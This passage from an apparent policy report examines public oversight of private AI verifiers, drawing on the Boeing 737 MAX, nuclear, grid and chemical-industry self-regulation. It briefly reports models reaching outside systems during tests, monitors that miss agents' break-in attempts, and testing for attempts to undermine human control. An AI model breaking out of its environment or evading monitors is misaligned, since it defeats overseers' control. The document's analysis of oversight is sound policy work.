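In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX airplanes. The certificate is the final check on an individual airplane, after the FAA has approved the design. In 2022 the agency also took over issuing these certificates for the Boeing 787 because of production problems.

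The FAA also kept more of the design review for itself. When it reapproved the Boeing 737 MAX in November 2020, its own staff decided whether the design changes complied with the rules, according to HSToday. The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee describes as a response to the crashes. Under the act, the FAA approves the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and it can penalize company supervisors who interfere with their work. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about critical design features.

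In September 2025 the FAA began returning the final checks to Boeing. The two issued certificates for some airplanes on alternating weeks, and over eight months the FAA found that production quality was comparable whichever of them issued the certificates. Boeing resumed issuing all certificates for the two models on July 20, 2026, according to the FAA (2026). The change doesn't affect the restrictions on delegating design decisions.

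The FAA therefore avoided the last stage of the mechanism, in which an agency can't take the task back. It still had inspectors who could do Boeing's part of the work, so it could compare Boeing's work with its own. But the correction was slow. The MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months, long enough for a developer that released a model every 75 days to release eight. The inspector general's website still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models, as Boeing did with MCAS on the 737.

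### What CAISSI can do now

Boeing's certifiers worked for Boeing, while most of the AI proposals would use outside verifiers. Outside verifiers have fewer reasons to hide a problem, but an agency that only reads verifiers' reports will lose its skills just as fast. Supporters of Hadfield and Clark's proposal know about this danger. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary, *What are regulatory markets*, uses the MAX as an example of a hybrid system that failed at "regulating the regulators".

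In the United States, CAISI is the obvious candidate for that job. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the draft Great American AI Act would have had it license and oversee the verifiers, with an authorized budget of $100 million.

The center's actual budget is far smaller. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP puts its funding at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year government loan. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the administration has asked for $28 million for fiscal 2027.

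IFP's method gives a rough idea of what these sums would buy. It allows $350,000 a year per employee plus 10% for overhead, then adds 10% of that total for outside contracts and 8% of it for computing. The last column below compares the computing budget with the $400,000 that METR's investigators used at OpenAI.

| Annual budget | Employees | Computing budget | Investigations like METR's at OpenAI |
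|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 appropriation) | 22 | $0.7 million | 1 |
| $15 million (with the loan) | 33 | $1.0 million | 2 |
| $28 million (2027 request) | 62 | $1.9 million | 4 |
| $84 million (IFP's estimate for all the center's tasks) | 185 | $5.7 million | 14 |

The center may divide its money differently, but on this estimate its appropriation would pay for about half as many people as the FAA had overseeing Boeing alone. Even $84 million could be too little. IFP assumes the center's tests could run for many years without major updates, which is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's plan to revise tests every quarter. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an expanded center with its own high-security computing would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up.

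The center is also struggling to keep staff. People have left, and it has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, lists six teams, including ones for cybersecurity and for chemistry and biology, and none of the six was hiring.

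CAISI's testing record is better than its budget would suggest. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it models with reduced safeguards or none, so testers could measure what the models can do when they don't refuse. Transformer reports that people in Washington rate CAISI's technical staff highly.

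The quality of those evaluations is harder to judge. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for several 2026 models list multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, which has less than a third of AISI's staff. CAISI may have reported problems privately, and Brundage and colleagues credit it with finding some that developers fixed. But it has stopped publishing its evaluations, so outsiders can't compare its recent work with AISI's.

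Other agencies have relevant skills. Under a June 2026 executive order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency must develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to the Office of Senator Budd (2026). A supervisor of verifiers could borrow NSA experts to check a hacking evaluation. They wouldn't be much help in checking evaluations of automated AI research. The NSA's director also decides when to share the classified tests' results with developers and researchers.

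CAISI's staff still run tests, so the agency hasn't yet lost its competence through delegation. The more immediate risk is that Congress will make it supervise a new industry before it has enough staff. The FAA had decades of certification experience before it created the 2005 delegation system, and its oversight of Boeing still failed.

### What an agency has to keep doing

The most direct way for the agency to keep its ability to judge technical work is to repeat some of the verifiers' tests. This gives its staff regular practice and also exposes false passes. The agency should choose the tests itself and include difficult ones, because rerunning an automated benchmark teaches staff little about judging an exercise with biologists.

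The FAA's comparison on alternating weeks wouldn't transfer well to AI. Boeing builds hundreds of similar airplanes, while five developers might release 25 major models a year. If the agency tested 12 and the verifiers tested 13, a difference in their findings might only reflect which models each had received. The agency would learn more by testing the same models as the verifiers.

The agency also needs tests that neither the developers nor the verifiers have seen. If a model does poorly on a verifier's hacking tests but well on the agency's, the verifier has probably missed some of the model's ability. The agency could also modify an openly available model to hide a dangerous ability, then ask each verifier to examine it. The agency would then know the correct answer, which it almost never does for a frontier model. Medical laboratories face a similar check when they analyze samples whose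 contents the test's organizers already know.

Secret tests stop being secret after enough use, so the agency needs people who can write new ones. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which says the benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry. Sharing this work with a private company makes sense as long as CAISSI's own chemists can find the benchmark's weaknesses and write a replacement. The center's chemistry and biology team does list creating benchmarks among its activities.

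Staff exchanges are a cheaper way to keep skills current. Agency staff could spend six months testing models at a verifier, and verifier staff could spend six months at the agency. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wants talented people to come to the center for "tours of duty". These recruits would arrive with recent experience, but if everyone stayed two years, half the staff would leave each year. The agency would need some permanent staff who remembered why it had distrusted a particular method or verifier. It would also need rules to stop officials from overseeing a company they hoped to join.

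The MAX case suggests two further duties that require less technical work. The agency has to decide for itself which tests are critical, and reconsider that decision whenever a developer changes the model or its tools. It should also require verifiers' employees to report serious concerns directly to the agency, so that a warning doesn't depend on their managers to pass it on.

### Whether this defeats the purpose of delegating

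The usual reason given for an agency to use verifiers, even when it can hire people good enough to check them, is that checking a sample of the tests costs less than running them all. How much less depends on how much work each test takes.

Suppose 25 major releases a year each need tests in four subjects: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, and attempts to undermine human control. That makes 100 tests. If each test takes four specialists three weeks, and each specialist works 45 weeks a year, an agency would need about 27 specialists to run them all. It would need between five and six to repeat one test in five.

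Five or six people can't cover four subjects, though. An agency with four specialists in each subject would employ 16, only about 40% fewer than it would need to run all 100 tests itself. Those 16 could run 60 of the tests, so delegation would save little public money.

If each test took ten times as much work, running all of them would require about 267 specialists, closer to Stein and colleagues' estimate of hundreds of staff. Repeating one in five would take about 53, enough to cover every subject, so the agency would save the full 80%. Sampling is therefore most useful for labor-intensive tests, such as long exercises with biologists. The agency might as well run all the automated tests and leave private evaluators to invent better ones.

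Hiring 53 specialists is also more realistic than hiring 267. Nguyen and colleagues believe the scarcest resource, both inside and outside government, is people who can run scientifically valid tests of frontier models. An agency that needs fewer of them can be more selective and leave more for the verifiers.

In the cheaper case, 16 specialists and two or three support staff would cost a little over $8 million a year by IFP's method, but that includes only about half a million dollars for computing. If each of the 20 repeated tests used half as much computing as METR's investigation of OpenAI, the computing would cost $4 million. The total would then be about $12 million, which is more than the center's whole appropriation, and the center already has 17 other assignments from the administration's AI Action Plan. The requested $28 million would probably be enough for a small supervisory team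 if the tests were this size. In the labor-intensive case, salaries and overhead for the 53 specialists alone would be about $20 million.

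## How the White House can take over the public role

Plans that put private evaluators under a public agency assume that the agency acts for the public under stable rules. A president can make that assumption false by directing the agency's staff, or by bypassing them with powers that have little to do with testing, such as export controls and government purchasing. There were signs of both in 2026, and a bigger budget for CAISSI wouldn't have prevented either.

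### From a canceled signing to the December deadlines

In May the White House nearly adopted a formal process. It invited the leaders of five AI companies to the Oval Office on May 21 to watch President Trump sign an order on voluntary reviews of frontier models before release. The draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, formerly the president's AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary reviews would turn into licensing.

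Trump issued a version of the order on June 2. According to CyberScoop, it shortened the 90-day timeline in earlier drafts to 30 days, gave companies considerable influence over which models it covered, and again stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

Ten days later, on June 12, the government issued an export control directive that suspended all access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone, including U.S. citizens, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

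*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing the national security concerns. The department never explained them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). The suspension had lasted 18 days, almost a quarter of the roughly 75 days Anthropic now takes to replace a model. Thomas reports that the White House also put similar pressure on OpenAI and later relented.

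Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes these interventions as an unstated policy, made company by company and outside formal rulemaking. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned of something like this 17 days before the export controls. They argued that canceling a mild review process would not keep the government out of AI. Officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case, and in a crisis the White House would improvise and probably overreach. The June 2 order complicates their argument a little, because a voluntary process existed on paper by the time of the export controls, though it didn't restrain anyone.

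The White House then turned to commitments from the companies. On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

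On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former SEC chairman, leads it with other officials, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump promised that the force would consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, among others (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). He did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

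The force met the six companies on December 3 and agreed with them on dates for the commitments that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by then.

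### What the accord leaves open

The accord has four layers. A company sets up controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. The board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Nobody outside the company has to approve the auditor. The published terms require an "independent" auditor but don't define independence (quoted at length in Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

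The auditor must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company designs a monitor to catch 60% of its agents' attempts to break into outside systems. An auditor who finds that it catches 60% can truthfully report that it operates as intended, even though it misses the other 40%. This problem is harder to avoid because the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to write common standards, so a shared benchmark may come later, but the companies would write it themselves. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

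The findings go to the board committee. The companies didn't promise to publish them or to send them to CAISSI or the Super Intelligence Force. They said they were confident that the four layers would reassure customers and the public, but it is hard to reassure people with findings they may never see.

The accord has no stated penalty for a breach. Trump called it morally binding and compared it to a constitution, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The FTC might be able to add a legal consequence, since it can act against companies that deceive their customers, which could include a company that publicly promised an outside audit and never got one. But the FTC's chairman also helps lead the force that negotiates the promises, so enforcement would depend on whether he and the president wanted it.

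Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He argued in *The empty national AI policy framework* that the main question is whether democratic institutions or the people who hold power over AI will write its rules. He doesn't seem to object to industry expertise as such. When AI executives offered the G7 governments a shared process for setting standards, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting, provided that governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable.

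The accord supports his complaint. The companies keep three of the six functions of oversight. They set the acceptable risk, design the tests and choose the evaluator, and nobody clearly has the power to compel them. This was more or less the intention. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

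The accord still has some value. No federal law requires the six companies to hire outside auditors, and the first mandatory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. If the companies keep to the dates, they will have auditors in place sooner than any statute would have required, and a later law could specify what those auditors must check.

The White House can take over the public role even while asking for little. It asked for little in the order of June 2, and then suspended two models. The companies define ordinary oversight, but the White House can still stop a particular company without having to give its reasons. Because there is no published standard a developer could meet to protect itself, it has more reason to stay on good terms with the president's staff.

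According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House also announced that at the December meeting the force and the companies had "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may well be right, but a political body was vouching for a technical finding jointly with the companies whose discoveries were being assessed. A testing agency could have published the same finding with its evidence.

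### Who the testing center reports to

The Associated Press reported on November 8 that officials at CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In the version carried by ABC News, its sources were two former government officials who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but replied that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers, and would ensure American leadership.

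An earlier account supports what the two anonymous former officials said, which would be weak evidence alone. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that about six months before October, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. The three senior officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information about coordination problems, so the administration may have had an ordinary managerial reason for these changes.

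This is probably the clearest case of drift in American AI oversight so far. CAISI is still formally part of the Commerce Department, and Congress hasn't changed its duties, but others seem to be directing at least some of its work. Turnover also left its leadership in a poor position to resist. The administration fired a director within days of hiring them in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

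Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress the center's findings to please the industry. It could do this without ordering anyone to lie. If CAISI found a serious weakness in a model a week before release, someone in the White House could ask for another round of review while the release went ahead. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders would have difficulty noticing because the center stopped publishing its evaluations. Congress began asking in August why it had stopped.

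Others think the move could help, because a small office closer to the president may get more attention and money. That is a serious argument, given a budget of $10 million. It would be more convincing if the center resumed publishing, because outsiders could then see whether it had given up candor to gain influence.

Who the center reports to would matter even more if a law made it supervise private verifiers. Whoever directed its staff could then influence which verifiers kept their licenses, and a verifier that had embarrassed a favored developer would have reason to fear losing its license.

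### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress has traditionally protected regulators from the White House by putting each agency under several commissioners with fixed terms, whom the president can dismiss only for causes such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner of the FTC, without alleging neglect or misconduct. She sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Trump v. Slaughter*.

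According to Thomas, the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. A commissioner who refused a White House request to clear an AI model could once have kept the job, but may now be fired the same day.

The case changes little for CAISSI, which sits inside a department whose secretary the president could always dismiss. But it rules out the obvious remedy of giving oversight to an independent agency. The president would still control the people in charge if Congress moved the center into a new independent commission, or had the SEC supervise a private regulator, as the Treasury plan reportedly would. Thomas therefore thinks formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one supervising agency over another. He would choose an agency for its expertise, and he expects any agency's attitude to follow the party in power.

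### Can a private board be more independent than an agency?

Thomas concludes that the independence has to come from the private side, because the president can't fire the governors of a nonprofit corporation. Private bodies would then protect the public from the agency, in addition to their usual role in these proposals as experts who need a public agency to keep them honest.

The argument holds only while courts regard the board as private. If a court accepted the Washington Legal Foundation's view that such bodies exercise the president's power, *Slaughter* would presumably let him dismiss the governors too.

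Even without that, the president would have some influence over who sits on the board, because the supervising agency could veto anyone elected to it. If a board like FINRA's, with 12 independent governors and 10 from industry, had five-year terms that expired at an even rate, two or three independent seats would come open each year. If the agency vetoed every candidate for those seats and accepted the industry's candidates, the independents could be down to nine, and in the minority, in little more than a year. A statute could prevent this by letting governors stay on until a successor arrives. But about 18 of the 22 governors' terms would still expire during a four-year presidency, and the agency could reject anyone it expected to be difficult. It couldn't install its own candidates, which is a real limit on the president's influence.

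Government purchasing gives the White House a way to pressure the board's members through their employers. Thomas suggests that the government could buy only from developers that follow the organization's standards, as an incentive to join. A White House that disliked a standard could instead hint that contracts would go to developers who opposed it. It would need to persuade only five of the ten industry governors to block any candidate for an independent seat, because a candidate needs a majority of them. According to Zafar, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the June export controls. Such a label can cost a company defense business. The two actions show that a developer can face pressure from several parts of the government within a few months, though their order doesn't prove that they were connected.

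Officials could also grant early access to models as a favor. The order that Trump declined to sign in May would have let the government help select "trusted partners" to try new models before release. A classified NSA benchmark would have determined which models were covered. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but conceded that it gave officials a way to favor some companies over others.

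The board could not have stopped the June export controls. Even if Fable 5 had passed all of the organization's tests, the Commerce Department could still have shut it down under a different law. The White House could also stop a new test, because no binding rule can take effect until the supervising agency approves it. Thomas's safeguards would help more in that case, since the agency would have to give reasons and a court could review them.

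A private board could protect the evidence. If an independent organization had tested Fable 5 and published the results, Anthropic could have presented them in court, and members of Congress could have asked the Commerce Department what it knew that the testers didn't. Pressuring a dozen governors with other careers is also harder to keep quiet than pressuring one official who wants to keep a job. A private board therefore seems likely to be more independent than an agency in what it finds, but not in what happens to the model afterwards. That is less than Thomas hopes for, but more than CAISSI can offer while its evaluations stay unpublished.

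### The case for executive control

Involving the White House has advantages. It can act within days, as it did in June, and a model found to help attackers shut down hospitals would justify that speed. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a three-month period in which developers released six models, and doubt that CAISI could have reviewed that many within a 90-day window. The White House can also bring together departments that otherwise wouldn't cooperate.

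The White House also has access to intelligence. The Director of National Intelligence may know that a foreign government has stolen a model, or that a criminal group is using a technique that testers consider theoretical. Most private evaluators would never see this information, and some of it may be too sensitive even for those with clearances.

Neither advantage requires the White House to decide about individual models. A statute could let an agency suspend a model for a few weeks and justify the order afterwards, and intelligence officials could brief the agency. An agency that had to give its reasons to a court, even in a closed hearing, would find it harder to use a security claim as a pretext.

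The argument from electoral accountability is harder to answer. The president is elected, while FINRA-style governors and METR's researchers are not. How much risk the country should accept is a political choice, and people who want officials to make it can't easily object when the president does. Politicians also hear from people outside the industry. Days before the canceled signing in May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies of the president's movement urged him to require testing of advanced models.

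But voters can only judge decisions they know about, and they never got an explanation of the June controls. Trump did say publicly why he called off the May ceremony, but voters learned from an unnamed official about Sacks's phone call that morning. Trump also can't run for a third term, so voters who dislike his decisions on AI can punish only his party. An elected president has a strong claim to set the acceptable level of risk in public, in advance and for every developer, but a much weaker claim to negotiate it privately with one company over a model already on sale.

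## Arrangements that have lasted and the conditions they share

The division of work between private experts and a public agency changed greatly in securities, auditing and aviation, but such divisions don't always change that much. In nuclear power, a private body has inspected American plants for more than 45 years alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses them. Until 2026, neither had taken over much of the other's work.

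### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the utilities that owned nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, drew on more than a hundred interviews to describe how the industry changed. The title refers to the utilities' position after the accident, when a mistake at one plant could cost every owner its investment because neither the public nor Congress was likely to distinguish carefully between good and bad utilities.

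The Price-Anderson Act strengthened this dependence by making reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any plant, an arrangement that the nuclear commentator Devanney calls a "suicide pact." It was also easier for the utilities to help one another because there were few of them and government regulation limited competition between them, as Rees observed (cited in King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000).

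INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025) describes inspections in which a team that includes staff from other utilities visits each plant about every two years and compares it with standards that often exceed federal requirements. The team examines equipment and how managers and workers treat safety, and it briefs the utility's chief executive. The utility receives a written report and an overall numerical rating. Since 2014 INPO has also monitored plants' data between visits, and it gives more attention to plants whose performance seems to be declining. INPO has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. It expected utilities to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

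INPO shares its evaluation reports with the industry's collective insurer, so a poor evaluation can raise a utility's insurance rates. If a utility won't fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can take it up with the utility's chief executive and then with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. Membership is voluntary, but Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

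Members may not show INPO's reports to outsiders, and INPO expects them not to use the reports for competitive advantage. INPO argues that plant staff would be less frank without this confidentiality. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to keep its copies of the reports secret too.

Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives and harsh private criticism from peers, rather than to federal authority or penalties. According to King and Lenox, Rees also stressed the NRC's role as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. A utility that ignored its peers therefore risked NRC action as well as embarrassment.

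INPO works alongside the NRC, whereas the private bodies in most AI proposals would do the agency's work for it. The NRC sets the legal minimum, inspects nuclear plants against it and punishes violations. INPO applies a higher standard that has no legal force, so it can change that standard without the NRC's approval. If INPO closed, the NRC would still have the powers and inspectors it needed to regulate the plants. Nuclear power is therefore much stronger evidence for adding private inspection to public inspection than for replacing public inspection with private.

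American reactors operated about 60% of the time in the year after the Three Mile Island accident and more than 90% of the time by 2010. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that linked the work of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

It is harder to say how much safer the plants are. No American power reactor has melted down in roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. By the same 3/n formula used for AI tests, this record rules out only a rate above about one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, or one every 16 years for a fleet of 95 reactors. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had corroded most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel, although both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant.

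### The NRC cuts its own inspections

For decades the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) continued to do its own inspections. In 1991 Congress's audit office, the GAO, found no evidence that the NRC was replacing them with evaluations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). However, the NRC had sometimes skipped a safety notice because INPO had already sent one. It also came to rely on INPO for training programs in operations and maintenance, according to a former NRC official quoted by Camacho.

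The balance began to shift more noticeably in 2026, after the president ordered the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed changes that, together with earlier ones, would cut direct inspection hours by 38%, from 2,012 to about 1,250 a year at a typical two-reactor site.

The commissioners approved a modified version in March. They kept a team inspection that the staff had wanted to drop, but reduced a major engineering inspection from once a year to once every three years, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). In a separate vote, they decided to let plant operators lead the mock attacks that test a plant's security. The NRC will switch from leading these drills to observing them by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline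 security programs* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* compares the new drills to professional wrestling.

The NRC's staff justified the inspection cuts by citing the industry's record. Events that could have led to an accident have fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and emergency shutdowns by about half. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has worked for a utility and in INPO's organization. In *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (NRC, 2026), a conference session transcript, he says that this performance and INPO's part in it give him confidence in the changes. But the plants achieved that record under the inspections that the NRC is now cutting, so the record can't show that they would have done as well with fewer.

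*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* supports most of the staff's plan but warns against treating INPO as a replacement for the NRC. Crowell recalls that before Three Mile Island the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to existing ones. He adds that the NRC is raising its threshold for recording a problem, so some problems will appear only in a plant's own records. This could make a decline harder to notice just as inspectors are spending less time looking for one.

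The commissioners voted openly for the cuts and published their reasons, so the cuts are a reform. But INPO may gradually become the main inspector of American nuclear plants, though nobody voted for that. The NRC plans to review its formal agreement with INPO only after an assessment due in December 2028. By then, the two bodies will have worked under the new division for more than two years.

### Electricity before and after the 2003 blackout

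The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body founded in 1968, wrote voluntary rules to keep the power grid stable. On August 14, 2003, a blackout hit eight US states and Ontario and left up to 50 million people without electricity, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later*. An Ohio power company and others whose failures led to the blackout had largely ignored many of these rules, CBS News reported.

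The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) concluded that the companies could have prevented the blackout. The first of its 46 recommendations was to make the rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. According to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004), the task force also found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier outages and wanted NERC's funding to be independent of the companies it oversaw.

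A failure on one power company's lines could black out another's customers, but the companies still broke the rules. Shared losses gave the industry a reason to write good standards, but evidently didn't give each company enough reason to follow them.

Congress made the system mandatory in 2005. NERC, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, became a self-regulatory organization under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and its standards became binding in 2007. NERC can fine companies, subject to FERC's review. The industry's experts still draft the standards, but the power to approve and enforce them became partly public.

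FERC can also influence what NERC's private experts work on. In 2013 gunmen fired on an electrical substation in California, and in March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a standard on physical security. NERC finished its draft in less than three months, and FERC approved it about six months later, in November. This suggests that a deadline for the private experts isn't enough to make the whole process fast.

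### A program without sanctions

The chemical industry had a similar problem with its reputation. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt.

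Responsible Care had more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies had to work on reducing their waste, for example, but chose their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association, and nobody outside had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program but had never done so.

King and Lenox tested whether the program's members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The program grew from 130 member companies in 1990 to 160 by 1996. Because these companies were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

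The researchers used the Toxics Release Inventory, to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted 246 chemicals by how small a spill would require emergency action. A pound of arsenic therefore counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and each branch of the industry, they then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit:

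relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

They standardized this difference to compare facilities in different branches, and averaged it across each company's facilities. A company improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

Companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and dirtier than similar companies. After joining, they improved more slowly than nonmembers. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relied on only the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it had little chance of detecting an effect. They are cautious about claiming that the program did harm, but they found no evidence that it helped its members improve.

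The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Nonmembers reduced theirs faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. Without the comparison group, observers could have credited Responsible Care with an improvement that was happening anyway. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have been a "smoke screen" that made companies with different records look alike to outsiders. They also acknowledge that their models explained little of the variation, and that members might have improved in ways that emissions data don't capture.

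By 2002, the industry had replaced the program's old codes with a new management system and added a security program with third-party verification, according to its reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the overall program.

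### Five possible conditions

The three programs suggest five conditions that might help a private overseer stay useful without taking over the public agency's role or shielding the industry.

| Condition | INPO | NERC since 2007 | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible public threat | NRC can fine or close a plant | FERC can penalize companies | No agency enforced the codes |
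| Shared losses from one company's failure | Reputation and accident costs | Blackouts spread between companies | Mainly reputation |
| Supervisor able to check | NRC has its own inspectors at each plant | FERC reviews standards and penalties | None |
| Finance independent of single clients | Dues from 22 members | Charges passed on to electricity users, with a budget FERC approves | Dues to a trade association |
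| Slow or well-understood technology | Mostly reactors that have run for decades | Mostly established grid equipment | Mostly established chemical processes |

Responsible Care had mature technology and members who shared a bad reputation, but it lacked an enforcer and an outside check. The grid before 2003 also lacked both. The public threat and the capable supervisor therefore seem more important than the other conditions. King and Lenox reach a similar view and propose that "informed outsiders" administer sanctions.

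Three programs are too few to establish much, because five conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and these programs cover only a few. Also, INPO and NERC are on the list because they lasted. The private securities regulator that protected Nasdaq's dealers had a public supervisor with strong legal powers and oversaw a well-understood business, so those conditions don't guarantee good oversight.

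The choice of industries is biased too. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. The comparison therefore leaves out industries that were never under enough pressure to try. It also leaves out any under so much pressure that the government did the whole job itself.

The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered whether the oil industry could copy INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission saw the same dependence on the "lowest-performing members" in both industries. But the article notes that nuclear power had only 26 owners, which made the model easier to run. Frontier AI has even fewer companies, so in this respect it resembles nuclear power more than oil.

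### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

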